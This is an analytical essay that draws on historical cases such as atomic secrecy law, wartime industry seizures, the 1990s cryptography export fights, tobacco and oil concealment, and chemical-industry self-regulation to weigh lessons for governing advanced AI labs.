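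While diplomats argued about international control, Congress was deciding who would control atomic energy at home. In October 1945, the army supported a bill that would have given it a large role. Many younger atomic scientists campaigned against the bill, although Oppenheimer and other senior figures supported it, and a rival bill for civilian control became the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think the campaign left the scientists less time to work on international control and made that issue more partisan.

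The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission, ownership of all fissionable material in the country and of nearly all the plants that could make it. The Act also banned patents on inventions useful only for atomic weapons or for producing fissionable material. It revoked existing patents of this kind, but their owners could claim compensation.

The Act also reversed the usual rule that information is public unless an official classifies it. All data on making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power was "restricted" from the moment somebody thought of it until the Commission released it. Lawyers later called such information "born secret". On a literal reading, a physicist who had never worked for the government could break the law by publishing her own idea.

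General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime atomic bomb project, supported publishing its official account, the Smyth Report, partly because it would mark the limit of what anyone could say in public. He did not expect it to help the Soviets much, but their secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

Companies could still work in the industry as contractors. DuPont had built and run the plutonium plant at Hanford during the war for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. It chose to leave in 1946, and General Electric took over. Firms that wanted to own reactors had to lobby for a new law, and in 1954 Congress allowed private reactors under licence. Private companies could not own the nuclear fuel until 1964. The monopoly on ownership therefore lasted eight years for reactors and eighteen for fuel, but the rule on secrecy is still in force.

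The best-known test of the secrecy rule came in 1979, when *The Progressive*, a small magazine, planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had worked from public sources and interviews. A federal judge stopped publication in March. That September a newspaper printed a letter from another amateur with similar information. The government then dropped its case, and the magazine published the article in November. No higher court ruled on whether the government can make a private citizen's own ideas secret.

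An AI law similar to the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 might make details of how to train the most capable models secret by default. It would be harder to enforce than the 1946 Act because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, knowledge of AI is already international and largely public. It would probably work best for information that only a few companies have, such as the trained models.

### Railways and telephones in the First World War

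The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 with hundreds of separate railway companies. Their executives formed a board to coordinate traffic voluntarily, but trains loaded for export blocked the eastern ports, and by winter parts of the country were short of coal. President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways on 28 December, under a 1916 law that let the president do so in wartime.

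Congress set the terms in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The government would pay each railway up to its average annual operating income for the three years to June 1917. It had to return the lines within 21 months after a peace treaty, in about the condition it found them in. A company that disliked the government's offer could take its claim to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims.

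An average of past income suited an established railway but would suit a fast-growing company badly. Suppose an AI lab earned operating income of $1 billion, $4 billion and $16 billion in three successive years. The same formula would pay it

(1 + 4 + 16) / 3 = $7 billion a year,

less than half of what it had just earned. Many labs lose money, so a formula based on past income might pay them nothing. A lab's lawyers would probably want compensation based on its market value, as well as terms on who kept any models that it trained under government control.

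The government returned the railways to their owners on 1 March 1920, after 26 months of federal control. It had run them at a heavy loss, partly because it raised wages more than fares and freight charges. The railway unions wanted permanent public ownership, and the official in charge had asked for five more years of federal control. The companies lobbied for a return to private control and got it, with a guaranteed income for the first six months.

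The federal government controlled the telephone companies for less time, from August 1918 to the end of July 1919. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, was in charge of the network and had long wanted the government to own it. AT&T, which dominated the industry, chose to bargain with him and fared well. Its contract protected its usual dividend, and its managers kept running the system. Burleson also raised telephone rates, which companies had struggled to persuade state regulators to allow. When states objected, the Supreme Court upheld his power to set the rates.

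Clarence Mackay, who controlled a rival telegraph and cable business, fought back instead. Burleson removed him from managing his own telegraph company, and a federal judge dismissed his suit over the seizure of his undersea cables. The government returned the cables before the Supreme Court decided the appeal, so the justices treated the dispute as moot.

AT&T did better than Mackay, but that doesn't prove bargaining works better than resistance. AT&T was so large that Burleson could hardly have run the telephones without its managers. A lab would have a similar advantage if few people outside it understood its systems.

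### The steel seizure of 1952

President Harry Truman tried to take over an industry without a law like Wilson's. In 1952, during the Korean War, steel companies refused to raise wages unless they could raise prices by more than the government would allow, and steelworkers planned to strike on 9 April. Truman feared that a strike would cause a shortage of weapons, so on the evening of 8 April he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the company presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

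The companies complied under protest and went to court at once. A government lawyer told the trial judge that only elections and impeachment could limit the president's power in an emergency, but the judge ruled against the government. The case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, reached the Supreme Court within weeks, and on 2 June the justices ruled six to three for the companies.

Justice Hugo Black, who wrote the main opinion, reasoned that a president's power to act must come from Congress or the Constitution. No law authorised this seizure. Two laws let the government take property in some circumstances, but the government's lawyers admitted that it had not met those laws' conditions. In 1947, Congress had considered allowing seizures in labour disputes and decided against it.

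The only other possible source of authority was the Constitution. Truman's lawyers relied on his role as commander in chief, but Black answered that commanding an army in Korea did not give a president power over factories at home. They also relied on his duty to see that the laws are carried out, but Black replied that this duty applies to laws made by someone else, and that Truman had made a law himself.

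Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who thought a president's power depends on what Congress has done. He considered that power strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category.

The three dissenting justices thought the emergency was real. They pointed out that earlier presidents had acted first and asked Congress later, and that Truman had promised to obey if Congress told him to stop. Congress had neither approved his action nor ordered him to end it.

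Truman gave the mills back the same day, and the workers went on strike for more than seven weeks. The settlement raised their pay and let the companies raise prices. The seizure had lasted eight weeks, so going to court got the steel companies their mills back quickly, but it did not settle their dispute with the union.

The ruling would help an AI lab if a president seized the lab without legal authority, but much less if Congress had authorised the takeover, as it had for the railways. The lab would then argue mainly about compensation, because the Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use.

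### Cryptography, from the 1970s to 2000

The American government kept a near monopoly on advanced cryptography until the mid-1970s, mostly through the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks other countries' codes. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, followed by three researchers at MIT, published ways for strangers to exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Foreign governments could use these methods too.

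In July 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private citizen, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that presenting cryptography research at an international meeting might violate arms export law. Martin Hellman of Stanford spoke anyway. On the advice of the university's lawyers, he presented his students' papers himself, because a long court case could have damaged their careers. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but withdrew it within months, after he and his university protested.

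The NSA then tried persuasion. In 1981, a group of academics and officials recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the agency before publication. Many did, and the agency seldom asked for changes. But a voluntary system could not stop someone determined to release a paper. In 1989, Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. John Gilmore, a programmer, obtained a copy and posted it online.

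Export rules had more force because the government treated encryption software as a weapon, and selling weapons abroad required a licence. In the early 1990s the only encryption products that companies could easily export had weak keys, typically of 40 bits, which allows about a trillion (2⁴⁰) possible keys. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, complied by selling a 128-bit version in the United States and a 40-bit version abroad. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from the weaker version in eight days, using computers at his institute. Searching every 128-bit key at the same speed would take about 3 × 10²⁶ (2⁸⁸) times as long.

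In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper chip. It would encrypt telephone calls strongly, but two government agencies would each hold half of every chip's key, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to listen in. AT&T had developed a secure telephone with a different chip and agreed to use Clipper instead. The government promised to buy some of the phones, but few other customers wanted one whose calls the government could decrypt.

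Civil liberties groups and much of the computer industry campaigned against the Clipper chip. The most damaging criticism came from Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T. Before a call, each chip sent a block of data that investigators would need to find that chip's key, and the receiving chip tested the block with a 16-bit checksum. In 1994 Blaze showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed, which would take about 65,000 attempts on average. The call would still be encrypted, but investigators could not use the false block to find the key. The administration had largely given up on Clipper by 1996.

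Other people challenged the export rules. Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program for encrypting email, which spread abroad over the internet after its release in 1991. Prosecutors kept him under criminal investigation for about three years before dropping the matter in 1996. MIT's press published the code as a book because the rules did not restrict printed books. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program, and in 1999 a federal appeals court agreed that computer code was speech protected by the Constitution. The court later withdrew that decision so that more judges could rehear the case.

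Companies lobbied Congress, complaining that foreign competitors were winning customers who wanted stronger encryption. Some also moved work abroad. RSA Data Security, a leading encryption company, set up an Australian subsidiary in 1999 to sell products it could not easily export from the United States.

In January 2000 the government allowed companies to export most consumer encryption products of any strength after a one-time review. Bernstein's court victory may have hastened the change, which officials announced four months after the ruling. Commercial pressure was probably at least as important, because online shopping needed strong encryption and foreign companies were ready to supply it. The export rules had still delayed the spread of strong encryption for years, and some officials may have expected no more than that.

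Companies and researchers had so many options partly because encryption was easy to write and copy. An AI lab could publish a trained model just as easily, and nobody could recall it. But training one of the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which a lab cannot quickly move abroad. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) likewise finds physical assets far easier to govern than nonphysical ones.

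## Comparing several cases chosen by a rule

Writers on AI mostly chose the cases in the preceding sections because they already knew how those cases ended. A rule for choosing cases can reduce this problem. The researcher defines what counts as a case, such as any industry whose own scientists warned it of a public danger, then studies every case that qualifies, however it ended. Other people can apply the same rule and check whether they get the same cases. By comparing the cases, the researcher may also notice that a factor that seemed decisive in one was missing from another that ended the same way.

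The cases a rule selects still depend on the list of candidates. If a researcher applies the rule to 20 episodes that she and her colleagues happen to remember, she will miss any they have forgotten. Six projects between 2013 and 2025 used some kind of rule to choose several cases from which to learn about AI, and none began with a complete list.

### Risks that policy-makers faced before

MIRI, which also commissioned the study of Szilard, asked the researcher Jonah Sinick to look at how policy-makers had handled earlier risks. It wanted to know how well governments would handle the invention of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013) gives the first findings. MIRI had promised in advance to publish its whole email exchange with Sinick, so readers could also see the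 cases that produced nothing useful.

Sinick and MIRI agreed on six features that a useful case should share with AGI. They fit the two most instructive cases unevenly:

| Expected feature of AGI | 2008 financial crisis | Eradication of smallpox |
|---|---|---|
| It may become a threat at an unpredictable time | Yes, though financial crises recur | No, the disease was ancient |
| The world will have little experience of it | Unusually severe, but familiar in kind | Several countries had already eliminated the disease |
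| It may need difficult global coordination | Difficult, but mainly national | Yes |
| It may need much careful work in advance | Unclear | Yes, but mostly done before the campaign began |
| Policy-makers have strong personal reasons to solve it | Partly, to protect their reputations | Governments could stop paying for vaccination |
| Failure would be a global disaster | Harm on a smaller scale | About 2 million deaths a year by 1966 |

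Sinick thought the financial crisis was a small but significant reason to doubt that policy-makers would deal well with AI. A recession hurts most businesses and workers, including many powerful people, yet nobody prevented this one. Senior figures were overconfident and ignored warnings about excessive borrowing. Some risks fell outside every agency's remit, so officials could assume somebody else would deal with them. Sinick expected people who thought the danger from AI was small to reason the same way.

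His account of the crisis rested on one book, by a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve. The six features also left a lot to judgment. MIRI called smallpox "only somewhat analogous", sensibly enough, because the disease had been around for millennia and governments knew how to fight it. But smallpox arguably shares as many of the features as the financial crisis does, and MIRI still counted the failure in the crisis as evidence while drawing no encouragement from the success against smallpox.

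Other cases did not qualify because the stakes were too low or because the harm would fall mainly on people other than policy-makers. The highest estimate of expected losses from geomagnetic storms, which can damage satellites and power grids, was $30 billion a year. That comes to $1.5 trillion over 50 years, while the financial crisis cost Americans alone about $13 trillion. Climate change mainly threatened poor people in poor countries, so policy-makers had less personal reason to act than they would with AGI.

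The agreement to phase out CFCs might have been Sinick's best example of governments solving a global problem quickly, but he read only the first 100 pages of a book about it. MIRI drew no confident conclusions and listed more cases to investigate, including nuclear proliferation and recombinant DNA.

### Industries that governed themselves

Self-governance means private actors coordinate to reduce a risk to others, with little government involvement. In 2021 a summer fellow at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, looked for past cases that resembled AI development and asked what made self-governance more likely.

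The fellow collected 20 leads from the internet, from books and articles, and from colleagues, and spent one to two hours on each. Every lead received a rating of 1, 3 or 5 on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it concerned harm to outsiders, and whether it involved a technology. The first and last criteria had a weight of 2 and harm to outsiders had a weight of 1. An effort that scored 5 for private leadership, 5 for technology and 3 for harm to outsiders would therefore get

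(2 × 5 + 2 × 5 + 1 × 3) / 5 = 23 / 5 = 4.6.

If the 3 had been for private leadership instead, the score would have been 21/5 = 4.2. The fellow called the ratings highly subjective and used both the scores and intuition to pick the best seven cases. The fellow then dropped one for lack of information, leaving Szilard's campaign, Asilomar, and efforts by biology journals, synthetic biologists, makers of synthetic DNA and nanotechnology researchers.

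The fellow left out two criteria that would have helped with AI because an hour of reading wasn't enough to judge whether the actors had conflicting interests or whether the risk was complex and disputed. Conflicting interests are the main difference between AI labs and the scientists at Asilomar. Without the first criterion, a high score shows that a case involved private people and a risky technology, but those people may have had very little to lose by cooperating.

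The study proposed five factors that make self-governance more likely:

- **A visible danger.** The anthrax attacks of 2001 made people worry about the misuse of biology. Nanotechnology had no comparable event, and its effort failed.
- **The threat of regulation.** Several groups of biologists acted when it looked as though the government might do so first.
- **A small field.** Four companies controlled 80 percent of the market for synthetic DNA.
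- **Support from gatekeepers.** Large drug companies pressed their DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. Synthetic biologists had no such support, and their effort failed.
- **Support from eminent scientists.** A few seem to be enough, since others of equal standing opposed the rules at Asilomar.

Six cases are too few to establish these factors. All six efforts took place, so the study can't show what makes an effort more likely to take place. Showing that would have required similar industries where nobody tried. The cases could at best suggest what makes an effort succeed, and the study counted only Szilard's campaign and Asilomar as its clearest successes. Grace was less sure about Szilard's campaign. The fellow acknowledged that this campaign took place without any threat of regulation.

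With so few cases, irrelevant factors can easily look important. Suppose a factor has nothing to do with success and each case has a 50 percent chance of having it. It will look promising if both successes had it and at least one of the other four cases did not. The probability of that is

(1/2)² × (1 − (1/2)⁴) = 15/64 ≈ 0.23.

A researcher who considered 20 irrelevant factors would expect almost five of them to pass this test. The proposed factors are more plausible because there are independent reasons to think that, for example, four companies can agree more easily than 400. But most of the support for the factors comes from those reasons rather than from the test. Adding similar cases that failed would strengthen the evidence, such as another industry with a dangerous product and four large suppliers who never screened anybody.

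The fellow took the importance of visible danger as a reason to connect distant risks from AI with present concerns such as privacy and biased algorithms. The cases don't clearly support that advice. They involved atomic bombs and engineered germs, so they could equally support talking about the most extreme dangers of AI.

The evidence is stronger that governments often took over afterwards. Companies that made DNA had already agreed on two screening standards when the American health department published its own, which was weaker than both. A lab that adopts strict rules hoping a government will copy them should consider that the official version may be looser.

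### Standards in other industries

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered to pay people to write case studies of standards in other industries. He hoped AI companies would agree to test their systems for dangerous abilities and hold them back if their safeguards were inadequate. People disagreed about who should write such a standard, how expensive it could be before companies refused to adopt it, and who could check that companies followed it. He thought other industries had already faced these questions.

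By default, he offered to pay for up to 50 hours of work at $75 an hour or more. His criteria favoured cases with high stakes, strict audits and voluntary standards that later influenced the law. He also asked for studies of failures, and suggested credit rating agencies, which investors trusted but which misjudged the risks of bonds before the financial crisis. Each study was to answer similar questions about who wrote the standard, who audited it, how many companies complied and whether it worked.

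Karnofsky wrote the first study himself, on farm animal welfare, after talking with Lewis Bollard, a specialist in the subject. Some of the competing welfare standards describe what most farms already do and have nearly universal support, while charities maintain stricter ones that fewer companies join. People who revise a standard usually try to keep the companies that have already joined, so the first version may determine how strict the standard will be for years. Bollard believed that activists, including protesters who took no part in writing standards, had pressured many companies into accepting stricter ones.

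Companies also had reasons to keep promises that nobody audited. A whistleblower or undercover investigator might expose a false claim, and the claim could amount to fraud against customers or investors. An AI lab could take on the same risks, and so make its commitment more credible, by stating publicly and precisely what it will do. The comparison is weaker for audits, because an inspector can see whether a hen is in a cage, but finding out what an AI system can do takes skill and imagination.

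In 2024 Karnofsky published a list of about 40 studies. He had hoped to write up what he learned from reading them all, but released only the list. Its subjects include drug trials, credit card security and doping in boxing. Two studies deal with the Federal Aviation Administration and two with the Basel banking rules, so the list covers fewer cases than studies. It leaves out any study whose author did not agree to share it.

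Outside checks turned out differently in two of the cases. American car insurers fund an institute that crashes new cars and publishes the results. In 2012 it added a test in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. Most of the first luxury cars it tested did badly, and manufacturers strengthened their designs. This suggests that an outside tester with its own money can change its test once companies have learned to pass the old one. NASA's precautions against life from the Moon in 1969 were less consistent. It quarantined the Apollo 11 astronauts for about three weeks, but only after a recovery team had opened their capsule in the Pacific. A lab could make a similar mistake by closely guarding a finished model after letting it act on the internet during testing.

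Even simple facts about precedents need checking. Regulators work every day inside some of the banks they supervise, a precedent that Amodei cited. Three years earlier, Karnofsky had mentioned a claim that some regulators did this at financial firms, but said he couldn't confirm it and thought it was probably untrue.

### Four technologies compared

Vermeer used a different rule in his comparison for the American research organisation RAND. He chose nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering mainly because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. He also wanted technologies that differed from one another. This rule is good for testing popular analogies, but it can't identify useful ones that nobody has mentioned.

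He compared the technologies on features that affect how governments can control them:

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks to safety or security | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hard for newcomers to develop | Yes | Less so over time | No | No |
| Physical things to control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

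Vermeer thinks the best model depends on how AI develops, so he does not recommend a single one. If AI is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can track, an international body like the IAEA might suit it. If it poses little danger, governments could mostly leave it to private organisations, as they did with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, he suggests that trusted scientific bodies develop shared rules, as they did for genetic engineering. He warns against repeating the American government's long fight over encryption. Some of the weakened encryption that the government's export rules encouraged was still causing security problems in 2023.

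Several answers in his table are debatable. He treats biological weapons as a separate subject, so he says genetic engineering had no military use. The 2021 study of self-governance instead treats the two together, linking Asilomar to the new international norm against such weapons. Changing one or two answers could lead a reader to a different conclusion about which technology AI resembles.

The comparison is most informative within genetic engineering, where scientists asked for a moratorium more than once. They observed the moratorium on recombinant DNA research in the 1970s. By 2015 a technique called CRISPR had made it much easier to edit the DNA of human embryos, and scientists called for a halt until they could agree on how to do this safely and ethically. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known of his plans. A Chinese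 court sent him to prison for three years. When some scientists called for a worldwide moratorium in 2019, other leading scientists opposed it.

The two cases are close to a matched comparison, because the fields are similar and the proposed action was the same. Vermeer thinks the first moratorium worked because a small group of researchers had to agree on a narrow question about safety. Embryo editing raised harder ethical questions, involved far more people and attracted more commercial interest. We can't tell which of these differences mattered most, because the cases differ in all three. AI labs seem closer to the embryo case in each respect. Vermeer concludes that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed unless people first agree on the dangers.

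### Two readings of the internet

Vermeer suggests that the early internet may have been the best case for governance led by private organisations. The American government paid for the first research and was an important early customer, but it left most technical decisions to engineers. In 1995 it stopped funding the main public network and handed the infrastructure to private companies. The arrangement sometimes frustrated the government. For example, the engineers' standards body once refused a government request to change the internet's protocols to make lawful wiretaps easier.

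*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats the same history as a missed opportunity. The internet's first designers built it for a small community whose members trusted each other. Researchers warned about weak security in the 1970s. In 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the network. It copied itself out of control and infected 5 to 10 percent of the machines within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and they became much harder to fix as businesses came to depend on the network.

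The two studies disagree partly because they chose the internet for different reasons. Vermeer chose it as a model of governance that people wanted to copy. The California report looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome. Anyone who selects cases that way is likely to conclude that governments should act early, because the cases are ones where acting early would supposedly have helped.

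Neither study can show whether a more secure internet would have saved a lot of money or grown more slowly. The California report's figures don't settle this, since one sentence puts the annual cost of the missed opportunity at millions of dollars and the next puts consumers' losses at 0.9 to 4.1 percent of GDP. Vermeer describes the underlying difficulty, known as the Collingridge dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but its harms are hard to foresee. By the time the harms are clear, changing it is expensive.

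An AI lab faces this choice when it designs ways for AI systems to communicate with each other. It could add security checks before other companies build on its design, which the internet's designers did not do. It would have to do this work before knowing which attacks to expect.

### What tobacco and oil companies hid

The California report's other two long cases are about companies that knew more than the public did. Strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer appeared in the 1950s, and the tobacco companies' own research confirmed the harm. They publicly stressed uncertainty and funded research organisations that called for more studies. One executive wrote that "doubt is our product". The first American rules, in 1966, required only one line on cigarette packs saying that smoking might be hazardous. The companies had lobbied for that wording over stronger warnings and opposed a South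 Dakota proposal for a skull and crossbones.

Lawsuits eventually exposed the deception. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories and agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

Oil companies also learned about climate change early. In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. They thought its concentration could realistically rise 25% by 2000. ExxonMobil's scientists later produced forecasts of warming that proved largely accurate, while the company publicly called such forecasts speculative. In 1980 an engineer from Stanford warned the trade association's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, the association published a booklet that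 played down the danger and promoted more use of fossil fuels.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes that governments should use companies' expertise but have independent experts verify the companies' claims. It warns against assuming that AI companies share the motives of tobacco and oil companies. It notes that many AI companies have published safety frameworks, but that only time will show whether they follow them.

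That caution is right, and the way these cases became known is another reason for it. Researchers can describe the concealment in detail because internal documents came out, often through lawsuits. The record leaves out companies that hid a danger successfully, and historians rarely study those that reported one promptly. These histories can't show how often companies hide what they know, but outside checks are worth having because the cases do show that a company can understand a danger well and still mislead the public for decades. A lab that wants people to believe its safety claims could let independent researchers examine the evidence behind them before any lawsuit.

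The report balances these cases with three short ones in which regulation worked: pesticides, building codes and seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern seat belt in 1959, and American law required belts in new cars from 1968, after opposition from carmakers. In 1984, 65 percent of Americans still opposed laws requiring people to wear them. Belts have since saved more than 8,900 American lives a year by one official estimate, and cars remain affordable. The report acknowledges that the comparison with AI is limited, because nobody can opt out of AI's effects on society the way a driver can reduce her own risk by buckling up.

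### Technologies that nobody built

Matthijs Maas, then an AI governance researcher at Cambridge, collected about 160 possible cases in which people delayed, limited or abandoned a technology. He sorted them by whether an actor decided alone, agreed with others or gave way to outside pressure. He also rated how strong the restraint was and how well each case might apply to advanced AI. The ratings were subjective, and he said many cases needed much more research.

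In some of the cases, a technology arrived late. The flying shuttle appeared only in 1733, after about five thousand years of weaving, apparently because nobody had thought of it earlier. Investors in England neglected mechanised sawmills because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. Japan's rulers restricted firearms for 250 years. In other cases, people abandoned a technology they had seriously considered. The United States gave up on nuclear-powered aircraft, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on weapons that would have spread radioactive dust. Edward Teller's design for a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima was never built.

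Some of these cases, such as the flying shuttle before 1733, did not involve a decision to hold back. The sawmill case is more useful for thinking about AI because it suggests that legal uncertainty can stop investment even without a ban.

Maas thinks people underestimate how often restraint happens. People remember the dangerous weapons that governments built and the treaties that failed to stop them, but technologies that were never built get little attention. Historians who do find them may assume they would never have worked. If Maas is right, the impression that competitors always build whatever they can comes partly from which records survive.

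One objection is that many abandoned technologies were too expensive or worked badly. Electric cars are a good test. They sold about as well as petrol cars in the United States in the early 1900s and then declined. Maas argues that they declined because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. A critic replied that batteries were too weak, noting that the energy they could store per kilogram rose about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone. A defender of the cultural explanation answered that the two causes are hard to separate. Electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter trips and didn't need a hand crank, and more demand for them might have brought more investment in batteries.

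The critic seems to have the better argument, because a short range makes a car worse for most buyers, whatever they think of its image. Sales to delivery companies would help settle the question, since those companies presumably cared more about cost and range than about looking masculine. Until someone settles it, electric cars are weak evidence of restraint.

Forgetting abandoned technologies and misreading why they were abandoned push estimates of restraint in opposite directions. Suppose companies and governments considered 100 technologies, built 50, abandoned 40 because of cost or poor performance, and abandoned 10 because of danger. Records survive for 45 of the technologies they built but only 15 of those they abandoned, including 3 abandoned because of danger. A historian who judges every motive correctly will find restraint in 3 of 60 cases, or 5 percent, though the true figure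 is 10 percent. One who counts every abandoned technology as restraint will find it in 15 of 60, or 25 percent. The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates that Maas could be right about forgotten technologies even if a catalogue like his makes restraint look too common.

Nuclear weapons programmes can be counted more reliably, because historians have looked hard for every one. States started or considered between 31 and 38 of them and abandoned most. Vermeer counts ten states that ever acquired the bomb, far fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared there might be by the 1970s. But the decision to stop often depended on allies, treaties or money as well as the danger, and some programmes barely got beyond discussion.

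Maas noticed that actors gave up technologies on their own more readily when the work would take a long time, the reward was uncertain and it would bring no profit along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the whole effort or the public disliked the idea. Most of these conditions are missing in AI, because several companies are competing and they can sell each new model while they work on the next. Maas did not argue that the world should stop developing advanced AI, or that stopping would be easy.

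### Where the comparisons agree

| Project | How it chose cases | Number of cases | Main lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, 2013 | Likeness to the arrival of AGI | Four examined, three more briefly | Policy-makers may neglect unlikely disasters |
| Self-governance study, 2021 | Scores on three criteria, plus intuition | Six from 20 leads | Visible danger and a small field help |
| Karnofsky's collection, 2023–24 | Likeness to AI safety standards, and who applied | About 40 public studies | No overall findings published |
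| Vermeer, 2024 | Prominence in debates about AI | Four | Agree on norms, and control physical things |
| *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, 2025 | Moments when regulation could have mattered | Three long, three short | Act early and verify companies' claims |
| Maas | Any sign of delay or abandonment | About 160 candidates | Restraint is commoner than people think |

The projects' clearest shared finding is that private promises work better when somebody outside the company backs them. The outside backer was a journal, a large customer or a government in the self-governance study, activists and whistleblowers in the work on farm animals, and independent experts in the California report. Several projects also support acting early, because people in a small field can agree more easily and the first version of a standard or a network is hard to change later.

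This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the projects share many of their cases. Asilomar helped shape the conclusions of both the self-governance study and RAND's comparison, and nuclear history appears in most of the projects. Two studies that base the same conclusion on Asilomar don't confirm each other. The lesson about outside checks has stronger support, because it also comes from the tobacco, oil and farming cases.

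The sharpest disagreement is over how much to expect of people in power. Sinick looked for dangers that policy-makers had to handle and ended up worried, mostly because they failed to prevent one crisis. Maas looked for technologies that people gave up and ended up more hopeful. Both could be right, since governments might be bad at noticing unlikely disasters but quite good at dropping projects that seem dangerous or wasteful. But each man's rule for choosing cases made one kind of case much easier to find. Vermeer ends his own comparison by quoting Maas's remark that "half the lessons from history are wrong, but we don't know which half".

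## Statistical studies of whether such actions worked

Companies in Responsible Care have cut their hazardous air pollutants by 6 percent, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care® Environmental Performance By The Numbers*. The Council is the trade association that runs the programme. The figure doesn't show whether the programme caused the cut, because pollution may have fallen just as fast at chemical companies that never joined.

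A case history has the same weakness. If a company joins after a bad year and then halves its emissions, the cause may be cheaper equipment or a stricter law. Emissions also often fall after a very bad year anyway.

To estimate what would have happened without a voluntary programme, researchers can compare its members with similar companies that did not join. But companies choose whether to join. A careful company may join because it already does what the programme requires, while one with a poor record may join to look respectable. This self-selection can make the programme look more or less effective than it is.

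### Responsible Care before outside checks

American chemical companies set up Responsible Care after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. Members of the trade association had to adopt six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes required "ongoing reduction of wastes", for instance, but set no amount, so a company could comply by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and by the late 1990s the association had never expelled a member for failing to meet the requirements.

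King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether members cut their emissions faster than other companies. They used the toxic-release reports that American factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 by 1996, but they owned about a third of the plants.

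The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each plant would normally emit, given its size, its type of product and the year. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions.

Companies that were dirtier, larger or better known were more likely to join. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. In one estimate, non-members' yearly rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points after 1990, while members' rate rose by about 2. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the whole period, so a member could easily have credited the programme with progress that non-members were also making.

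King and Lenox allowed for differences in size, visibility and past emissions, but members might have differed from non-members in ways that nobody measured, so they also compared each company with itself before and after it joined or left. Companies still seemed to improve more slowly as members, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect. They were cautious about saying that the programme did harm and more confident that it had not helped. They also noted that members may have reported their emissions more accurately, which would have made them look dirtier.

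In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger thought these results were hard to interpret. Few plants changed status, so comparing each company with itself over time gave little information. The figures for changes in output were also unreliable, because a plant whose output had fallen 20 percent might report the change as 0.8, 8 or 80.

To deal with self-selection, they looked for something that made a company more likely to join without directly affecting pollution at the plant they were studying. Suppose local politicians press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it has to make some of the improvements anyway. Membership covers all of Dow's plants, but the pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up a plant in Louisiana. If plants like the one in Louisiana get cleaner when their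 owners join for this kind of reason, the programme probably caused the improvement.

They found no such benefit. In their 2013 paper, which covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme. The average plant was cutting its pollution by about 4 percent a year, so the difference amounted to more than three years of progress. In an earlier draft with fewer plants, they mostly found no difference in pollution per employee, so the evidence that membership didn't help is stronger than the evidence that it did harm.

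The method would fail if Dow's engineers applied what they learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. But that would probably make the programme look better than it was, so it can't easily explain the result.

Membership could plausibly increase pollution if it protected companies from criticism. King and Lenox describe it as a kind of insurance, because after an accident a member can point out that it followed accepted practice. A company that feels safer from activists and lawsuits may make less effort to reduce pollution.

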